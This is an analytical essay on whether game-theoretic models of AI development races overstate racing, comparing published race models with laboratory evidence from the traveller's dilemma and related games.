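# Do AI race models overstate racing? The evidence from behavioural game theory

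## The argument and the game theory behind it

In an AI race, several developers, whether companies or states, each try to build more capable AI systems before the others do. Economists, political scientists and philosophers analyse these competitions with race models, formal models in which rivals choose between developing a technology faster and developing it more safely. Many race models predict racing, which here means giving up safety to develop faster. The usual reasoning is either that each developer does best by racing, whatever the others do, or that each races because it expects the others to.

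Behavioural game theory, which studies how people play games for real stakes in the laboratory, gives some reason to doubt such predictions. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who claimed less also gets a bonus taken from the other. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game with the larger share or let the total grow. Standard theory predicts that players will make the lowest possible claim in the first game and end the second immediately, but people often do neither. Race models may be wrong about AI developers in the same way.

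### Why an error would matter

The reasoning behind race models has spread beyond academic journals. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Policymakers hear similar reasoning. Root's analysis for the research institute RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and concludes that they would sabotage each other, although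 mutual cooperation would bring both the most growth.

If a lab wrongly accepts this picture, it races because it expects its rivals to race. Its rivals see it racing and draw the same conclusion, so the prediction comes true among developers who would all otherwise have held back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns of such a "self-fulfilling prophecy" between states, in which a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary. Underestimating racing is also risky, because a government that counts on developers to restrain themselves may not pass a law it needs.

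### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to them and their payoffs. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose. Where each player moves only once, the plan is a single choice. A payoff is a number that expresses how a player values an outcome, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* stresses that this value is not the same as money. If a lab's directors would feel guilty about an accident, their payoff for that outcome already includes the guilt.

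In the safety game below, the first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to set out the case for racing before arguing against it.

| | B develops safely | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops safely** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B develops safely, A gets 3 by also developing safely and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by developing safely and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is A's best choice whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both labs race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had developed safely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting is dominant although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A doesn't have to predict what B will do, only know its own payoffs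 and act on them.

Most games have no dominant strategies, and game theorists usually analyse those games using the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium of the safety game, since a lab that switched to safety while the other kept racing would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0. Mutual safety is not, since either lab could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the concept identifies stable outcomes but does not predict what the other player will do. Their example is a pair of friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so the friends cannot use the concept to decide where to go.

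Labs may also race over several rounds. Backward induction solves a game from its last move to its first, assuming that every later move will be rational. Suppose the two labs play the safety game ten times, once for each generation of their products, and both know that the tenth round is the last. In round ten, restraint can't bring any later benefit, so both race. In round nine, both know that they will race in round ten whatever they do now, so they race again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. A lab may threaten to release an untested system if its rival launches first, but if carrying out the threat would then hurt the lab itself, the rival can ignore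 it.

Without a known last round, lasting safety can be an equilibrium even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab develops safely until the other races, and then races in every later round. A lab that races first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If each lab values each round more than half as much as the one before, the losses outweigh the gain, so neither lab benefits from racing first.

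Game theorists have doubted that backward induction describes how people behave. Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection, discussed a chain store that faces twenty possible competitors in turn. Under backward induction, the store should fight none of them. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would still fight the early ones to deter the rest, and that he had met nobody who would do otherwise.

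### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt and deadlock

A small change to the payoffs can turn the safety game into a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to leave for a hare. Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a lab that cuts corners is itself exposed to the disaster it may cause. Each lab then prefers safety if its rival is safe (3 against 2.5) and racing if its rival races (2 against 0), so mutual safety and mutual racing are both equilibria.

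In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If lab A thinks that B will develop safely with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from safety and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so safety is better only if *p* is above 0.8. A lab that is 90 per cent sure its rival will develop safely does the same, but if reading a persuasive model lowers its confidence to 70 per cent, it races. The danger of a self-fulfilling prediction is therefore greatest when people mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma.

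Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their own matrix in this direction. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff for mutual racing to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But a lab still never does worse by racing. Against a safe rival, racing and safety now have the same payoff, and against a racing rival, racing yields 1 and safety yields 0. Safety becomes the better reply to a safe rival only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3.

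If the payoff for mutual racing in the original table is raised from 2 to 3.5, on the assumption that the technology is valuable and the added risk slight, racing is still dominant, but each lab now prefers mutual racing to mutual safety, a situation called deadlock. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of when states cooperate without a higher authority, argues that the word "cooperation" loses its meaning in such a case because the players have no common interest to realise. People outside the two labs may have a strong interest in safety, but the labs' payoffs do not include their losses.

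Oye's classification contains two more games. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both labs, so each wants to race only if the other develops safely. In harmony, developing safely is best whatever the rival does. The next table shows one lab's payoffs in all five games. It omits equilibria in which the players choose at random.

| Game | Both safe | Racing alone | Safe alone | Both race | Equilibria |
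|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | Both safe; both race |
| Deadlock | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | Both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | One races, the other is safe |
| Harmony | 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | Both safe |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI systems, follows a common convention by treating races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But both descriptions can fit the same developers at the same time, and which game fits can also depend on how much of the race one looks at. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoff is 2.4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing, 1 for mutual safety and 0.6 for safety alone, which makes the round a deadlock. However,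 unsafe rounds also add to a developer's private risk, the risk of a loss that falls only on that developer. Once the maximum of that risk exceeds about 13 per cent, two players who are always safe can expect more from the whole game than two who always race, which makes the whole game a social dilemma.

Rivals may also face different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

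### The argument in five steps

The case against race models can now be put as a chain of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Race models derive racing from equilibrium reasoning.
2. People cooperate more than equilibrium reasoning predicts.
3. An AI race resembles the games in which they do so.
4. AI labs and states behave like the people in the experiments.
5. Therefore race models overstate racing.

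Equilibrium reasoning does not always lead to racing, as the stag hunt and the endlessly repeated game have already shown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another example, using a model of two competing firms. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leading firm holds back so that safety work can catch up. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. The objection that people cooperate more than equilibrium predicts does not clearly apply to such a model at intermediate risk, because pacing is already one of the equilibria.

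The claim about people's behaviour is hard to test because experimenters control how much money the players earn, not how the players value it. Someone who gives up money out of concern for a partner has not refuted the theory of the prisoner's dilemma, because, given what that person cares about, the game was not a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a failed prediction may be due to the theory, to the game that the modeller wrote down or to the story that connects the game with the world. If people in experiments cooperate because they care about their partners, their behaviour is little guide to how an AI company would act if it felt no such concern for a competitor.

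The premises about resemblance extend the argument from laboratory experiments to AI races. Unlike the traveller's dilemma and the centipede game, an AI race may involve a risk of disaster shared by everyone. AI labs and states are also organisations that answer to investors or voters, whereas the typical participant in an experiment is one person.

Watching the labs does not settle which game they are playing, either. Oye quotes the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". Two labs that race may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they could just as well be in deadlock or in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. They may also be mistaken about their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast in AI is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view, so the fact that people are racing does not show that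 there is a prize worth racing for.

### Errors of level and errors of response

A race model can therefore predict today's behaviour correctly and still lead to bad advice. If two labs are racing in a stag hunt, credible assurance that the other will stop would stop both. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance would stop neither, because each lab would race even if it fully trusted its rival to stop. A model based on the wrong game correctly predicts the level of racing (how much there is under given incentives) but not the response (how racing changes when the incentives change).

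A model can also overstate how often developers race but correctly predict how a policy would change their behaviour. Suppose it predicts that developers will race in 90 per cent of cases without a fine and 60 per cent with one, while the true figures are 50 and 20. The model badly overstates racing in both cases, but it is right that the fine reduces racing by 30 percentage points. A government deciding whether to rely on voluntary restraint needs to know how often developers race. If it has already decided to act and is choosing between a fine and a subsidy for safety research, it mostly needs to know how much each would reduce racing.

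The simplest models are weakest at predicting how the amount of racing responds to changes in conditions. In a game played once, as Oye notes, only the order of the payoffs matters in theory. A prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone has a payoff of 3.1 has the same equilibrium as one in which the payoff is 40, so the predicted amount of racing is the same. Jervis (1978), however, argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that states in a prisoner's dilemma become more likely to cooperate as the gains from exploiting others and the losses from being exploited shrink, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Richer race models do predict how racing responds to conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms each favour pacing over racing. Those predictions could hold even if, under every set of conditions,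 real firms raced less than the model implies.

A claim that a model overstates racing needs an explicit benchmark, and the relevant one is what the actors in question would do under the same incentives. This differs from what would be best for society, since a model could predict the labs' behaviour perfectly while the amount of racing was still far too high. Students' behaviour under other payoffs may be evidence of what the labs would do, but it is not itself the benchmark. If fear of regulation already restrains the labs and a model leaves regulation out, their restraint shows that the model omits an incentive, not that developers cooperate more than their incentives suggest. Where a model has several equilibria, the critic must also say which one counts as the prediction. For example, two firms that paced themselves at an intermediate level of risk would contradict the claim that firms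 always race, but be consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model.

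## What AI race models predict and why

AI race models descend from models of patent races, which economists developed from the late 1970s to study firms competing to invent something first. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, research in those earlier models creates no common risk of disaster. AI race models add that risk, so each rival wants to be first but also has a reason to want nobody to go too fast.

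The first premise of the case against race models is that they derive racing from equilibrium reasoning. Testing this premise requires finding the step in each model that produces racing. Laboratory evidence counts against a model only if it bears on that step.

### Undercutting on safety

The best-known early model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could develop AI without any precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A disaster destroys everything any team values. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which studies promises to share the winnings of an AI race, builds on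 the same set-up.

The model also includes enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity, and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know everything about each other, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It can also make up for the gap in capability and win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4, so the follower undercuts. If the leader chooses 0.4, accepting defeat is worth 0.2. Winning is worth slightly less, because it requires a safety level just under 0.2,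 so the follower has no reason to undercut. The highest safety level the leader can keep in equilibrium is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster. In general, the highest sustainable level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead, an enmity of 1 raises the risk to at least 80 per cent, but teams with an enmity of 0.2 or less can be completely safe.

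In this model, teams race because they might be undercut, much as in the traveller's dilemma. If the two teams are equally capable, each can win by setting its safety level slightly below the other's, so they keep undercutting each other until safety reaches zero. This happens with any amount of enmity, however small. If people in experiments stop partway through such chains of undercutting, that is more direct evidence against this model than against any other in this section.

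### Racing by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) predicts racing without assuming that developers reason about equilibria. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional developers start safely and then copy the other's previous move. Developers tend to imitate strategies that earn more, though they sometimes make errors or experiment at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

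Each race takes a fixed number of development steps. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move faster, but they risk a private setback that wipes out all their earnings. If they are found out, they also earn nothing in that round. Every round brings a small benefit, and the developer who finishes first wins a large prize.

When the race is short and the prize is much larger than everything else, the outcome depends on two thresholds for the risk of a setback. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it but finish in two thirds of the time, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round unless a setback occurs. Mutual safety is therefore better for both only if the risk of a setback exceeds 33 per cent, which is the first threshold.

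Safety can spread by imitation only if the risk is much higher. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer always loses and earns nothing, while the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Suppose safe and unsafe opponents are equally common and *r* is the risk of a setback. Over one meeting with each, a safe developer earns 0.5 + 0 and an unsafe one earns 1.5(1 − *r*) + 0.75(1 − *r*), so safety does better only if *r* is above 78 per cent. For a speed advantage of *s*, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

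When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would all do better if they were all safe, but imitation makes most of them unsafe. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development is also better for the developers as a group, though this doesn't count the effects on anyone else. With these payoffs, imitation can produce racing even where safety is a Nash equilibrium. Once the risk exceeds 67 per cent, a developer facing a safe opponent earns more by being safe (0.5) than by being unsafe (1.5(1 − *r*)), but the simulated population still ends up racing until the risk reaches 78 per cent.

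The results change when the end of the race is far away, because the earnings from each round then matter more than the final prize. At a risk of 60 per cent, safe and conditional developers take over. When the risk is low, Han and colleagues find long races in which developers would benefit from taking more risks than they do. They report that their results also hold when the risk is shared and when more than two developers compete.

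Evidence that people don't reason their way to a Nash equilibrium doesn't count against this model, because it assumes that developers learn by imitation. That assumption is easier to criticise. Imitation requires many races whose results developers can compare, but the race to build the first transformative AI may happen only once. Experimenters have since turned the model into a game for human players.

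### More rivals, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. Each firm spends a larger share on speed when there are more firms. Splitting the same total resources among more firms therefore makes AGI arrive sooner and makes doom more likely when it does.

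When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that doom would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm expects a payoff of −50 if it stays out, because its rivals may cause a disaster, and −40 if it joins them. It joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

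Whether the firms race depends on what they expect from each other. If one of them can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors slow down too. Expectations matter in a stag hunt as well, but there each player has only two options, while each firm here chooses a degree of safety.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A government that limits computing power on the assumption that more resources always mean more danger could therefore increase the risk.

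Competition may also explain only part of why developers hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of competition from the effects of discounting future benefits and of the risk each developer imposes on the others. Even a developer without rivals might hurry if it cared little about the future. Experiments on cooperation between rivals can't show that such a developer would slow down.

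### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a danger, however large, won't stop a race if the catastrophe would hit everyone equally. His model compares the leader, who deploys AGI first, with the follower, who doesn't.

Suppose deployment costs the leader 10, the AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned (doing what its developer intends), and a misaligned AGI causes each side a loss of 100. An aligned AGI is worth *V* to the leader and nothing to the follower. The leader's expected payoff is 0.5*V* − 50 − 10, and the follower's is −50. The expected loss of 50 from misalignment appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a side compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever *V* is above 20, even if a misaligned AGI would cause each side a loss of 1,000.

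But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if *V* is above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because both sides want to deploy first even though they expect a loss from doing so. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000, the region would extend to 1,020.

The result depends on the assumption that if one side doesn't deploy, the other will. Tan compares leading only with following, not with neither side deploying. At a *V* of 60, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50, but if neither deploys, both get 0. Suppose that both sides can also wait, and that if both rush to deploy, each has an even chance of leading and so expects −40. The game in the suicide region then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side's best reply is to wait if its rival waits (0 against −30) and to deploy if its rival deploys (−40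 against −50).

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, which differs only in what happens to the side that waits, supports this reading. In the nuclear case, that side survives because the threat of retaliation keeps the other from striking. Its payoff is therefore about zero, and the loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out. With the numbers above, the threshold for a first strike would be 120 instead of 20.

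*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes the option that Tan leaves out. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second 20. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first, while a country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

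| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to baseline** | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the country bears the cost *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out (Tan's cancellation) and accelerating is better by 24. If the rival keeps to baseline, the country bears *c* only if it accelerates, so it prefers baseline when *c* is above 24. At a cost of 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but at 40 both mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are equilibria. In general, the threshold for *c* is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, and *x* is the chance that a country keeping to baseline still beats one that accelerates.

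Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. The best response to an accelerating rival is therefore the same in both models. They differ in whether the rival can still be expected to stop, a factual question that can't be settled with either model. Tan accepts that the leader could put safety first if reliable monitoring showed that a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, but he expects a new rush once the rival gets close.

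The cancellation also requires that one racing developer creates the whole risk. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their game. Suppose that the shared cost is 40 if one country accelerates and 80 if both do. Against an accelerating rival, a country now gets 36 − 40 = −4 if it keeps to baseline and 60 − 80 = −20 if it accelerates. Restraint is now the best choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a harmony game.

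Tan's cancellation also fails if each side thinks its own AGI is the safer one, and in this case the incentive to lead is stronger. If a side believes its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40 per cent, its expected loss from following is now 60, so it prefers to lead as soon as *V* is above 0. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the loss a catastrophe would cause. By the same calculation, a side that trusted its rival's AGI more than its own would be more willing to wait.

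Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. In rounds without AGI, the countries earn smaller returns from their technology. Restraint can then be an equilibrium even when *c* is only 10, if keeping to baseline earns more in those rounds than accelerating alone. When AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and countries stick to one pace throughout, baseline needs to earn about 1.6 more per round. When the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to earn 14 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when the countries believe that AGI will arrive soon.

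### How likely doom must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expresses the dividing line as a probability of doom. Two sides can each build a superintelligent AI or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and both get a payoff of 0. If only one builds, either it wins or it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and losing to the other side's aligned AI is as bad as winning is good.

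Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss from doom and *q* the probability that the winner loses control. Building while the other side pauses has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. A side prefers to keep pausing if this is below 0, that is, when *q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, say *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, the threshold is 10 per cent. Building alone is then worth 5 at a 5 per cent risk of doom, but −10 at 20 per cent.

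The essay uses this result to dispute the writer Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. In this model, that would be true only if doom were no worse than winning is good. The essay adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10 per cent or more. One reader objected that leaders might value winning much more than the essay assumes, for instance because a superintelligence could greatly extend their own lives. In the model, a higher value of winning, *W*, does raise the threshold.

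Even when the risk of doom is above the threshold, each side still has to trust the other enough to pause, as in any stag hunt. Just above the threshold, modest distrust is enough to restart the race. At a 12 per cent risk, with the same numbers, a side gets −2 if it builds alone, −19.6 if it pauses alone and −10.8 if both build, so it would pause only if it were more than 81 per cent sure that the other would too. At a 20 per cent risk, 44 per cent is enough.

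### When one firm's restraint buys time

Fudenberg and Koh's three outcomes (only racing, either racing or pacing, and only pacing) come from a model in which a single firm can reduce the risk. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a constant rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is close enough to the safety level waits for safety and its rival to catch up, and both firms then advance at the speed of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh use Markov-perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which firms respond only to the current state of the race.

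In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. If only one firm paces, developing at half speed, it gives up 1 of profit growth. If both pace, each gives up only 0.5, because its rival's slower development saves it 0.5. These two losses are the cutoffs for the effective hazard, a measure of the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development, *α* is the gain from a firm's own capability and *β* is the loss from its rival's.

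Below 0.5, the risk is too small to make slowing down worthwhile for the firms, even if both do it. This is a deadlock game, so experiments in which people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma give no reason to expect pacing. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms cared about the damage to others.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival will slow down too. With a hazard of 0.9, for example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up gets a payoff of 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing. It would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start. In theory, this loss of 1.5 per cent is enough to keep both firms racing.

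Above 1, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. The danger depends on the most capable system, which the leader controls until its rival catches up, so the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does. In the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues, holding back against a racing rival doesn't reduce the danger at all, which is why a high enough risk can rule out mutual racing in this model but not in theirs.

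However, a pacing equilibrium doesn't guarantee a safe path from every starting point. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continues. Fast safety research doesn't by itself rule out racing either. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough levels of risk, even if safety research is almost as fast as development.

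Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain because they delay the response to cheating. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after developing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. The rival may race in response, but it can't develop faster than full speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead.

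At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can therefore survive only if the delay in noticing cheating is short enough. With the profit rates above, a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing forever is worth 0.4. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once. Its value rises with the delay and reaches 0.4 at a delay of about 0.6, where 1 is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. Pacing fails at any delay if the risk is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the risk is above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

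### Where the charge of overstatement applies

The laboratory evidence is most relevant where the players would all prefer safety but equilibrium reasoning rules it out. This happens in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when the rivals are close, and in the two-choice games when the danger is small compared with the prize. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, cooperative firms might spend less on speed than the equilibrium implies. The charge that models overstate racing is much weaker where safety is already an equilibrium, and it does not apply where the firms themselves prefer to race. Han and colleagues' model depends on how developers learn, and Tan's on whether joint restraint is still possible.

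| Model | Solution concept | Risk | Is racing the only equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Nash equilibrium | Shared | Some racing is unavoidable if the lead is smaller than the enmity |
| Han and colleagues | Imitation and selection | Private; similar results if shared | Not an equilibrium model; racing prevails in short races unless the risk is high |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Equilibrium of a single choice | Shared | Racing is a matter of degree and increases with the number of firms |
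| Tan | Indifference between leading and following | Shared | Yes, above the deployment threshold, but joint restraint is not an option |
| Abraham and colleagues | Nash equilibrium | Shared | Only if the advantage of accelerating outweighs the shared cost (single-round game) |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nash equilibrium | Shared | Only if the probability of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*) |
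| Fudenberg and Koh | Markov-perfect equilibrium | Shared | Only if the risk is low |

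## The traveller's dilemma: when people refuse to undercut

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, two equally capable teams keep undercutting each other's safety until none is left. The same reasoning applies in the traveller's dilemma, which experimenters have paid people to play since the 1990s.

The economist Kaushik Basu devised the game in 1994 to question how economists think about rational behaviour. His Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes an airline that damages identical antiques belonging to two travellers. The manager doesn't know what the antiques are worth, so he asks each traveller to write down a price between 2 and 100 dollars without conferring. He pays both travellers the lower price. If the prices differ, he also takes 2 dollars from the traveller who wrote the higher price and gives it to the other.

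### How undercutting leads to the lowest claim

The best-known experiment lets players claim from 80 to 200 cents. With a bonus of 5, two players who both claim 200 get 200 each. If one claims 199 instead, that player gets 199 + 5 = 204, a gain of 4, and the other gets 199 − 5 = 194.

A claim of 199 is also never worse than a claim of 200. If the rival claims 199, it brings 199 instead of 194, and if the rival claims less, both claims bring the same amount. A player who thinks this through has no reason to claim 200. If both players know that neither will claim 200, 199 is the highest claim left, and 198 is better than 199 for the same reason. After 120 such steps, only 80 remains. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to claim 80. Neither gains by changing, because a player who claimed more would get 75.

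With a bonus of 80, claiming 199 against a rival who claims 200 brings 199 + 80 = 279. That is 79 more than matching the rival, compared with 4 more when the bonus is 5. Claiming 200 against a rival who claims 80 brings nothing, whereas matching the rival would have brought 80. With a bonus of 5, the same mistake costs only 5. The equilibrium is 80 in both cases, because undercutting a rival by 1 cent pays at every claim above 80 as long as the bonus is larger than 1 cent.

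The traveller's dilemma differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that no single claim is best against everything the other player might do. The best reply to a claim of 150 is 149, and the best reply to 100 is 99, so players have to predict each other. Playing the equilibrium can be expensive if the prediction is wrong. With a bonus of 5, a player who claims 80 against a rival who claims 200 gets 85, which is 119 less than they would have got by claiming 199.

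Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, find that the game contains two simpler ones. If players could choose only between two claims closer together than the bonus, such as 199 and 200, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the claims were further apart than the bonus, such as 80 and 200, the game would be a stag hunt.

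In that stag hunt, the larger the bonus, the more confident a player must be that the rival will claim high before doing the same. If the player thinks that the rival will claim 200 with probability *p* and 80 otherwise, 200 is the better claim when *p* is above *R*/120, where *R* is the bonus and 120 is the difference between the two claims. With a bonus of 5, a 5 per cent chance that the rival will claim 200 is enough. With a bonus of 80, the chance has to be more than two-thirds.

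### What people claimed at each bonus

Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt published the experiment in 1999, and Holt describes it in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (2005). Economics students at the University of Virginia played ten rounds in groups of about ten to twelve, with a new random partner in each round, and kept the money they earned. Different groups played with different bonuses.

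In the first round, claims averaged about 180 with a bonus of 5 and about 120 with a bonus of 80. With the bonus of 5, the average rose to 196 by the fifth round, while with the bonus of 80 it fell almost to the minimum. Players moved toward the equilibrium with experience only when the bonus was large. The last column of the table gives the averages for the final three rounds, from Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. All amounts are in cents.

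| Bonus | Gain from undercutting a claim of 200 by 1 | Confidence needed to claim 200 rather than 80 | Equilibrium claim | Average claim, last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4% | 80 | 195 |
| 10 | 9 | 8% | 80 | 186 |
| 20 | 19 | 17% | 80 | 119 |
| 25 | 24 | 21% | 80 | 138 |
| 50 | 49 | 42% | 80 | 85 |
| 80 | 79 | 67% | 80 | 81 |

The equilibrium prediction is almost exactly right in the bottom row and about as wrong as possible in the top row. Claims tend to fall as the bonus rises, and the overall effect is statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, although claims were higher with a bonus of 25 than with 20. Equilibrium reasoning therefore gets the level of claims wrong when the bonus is small, and it wrongly predicts that changing the bonus will have no effect.

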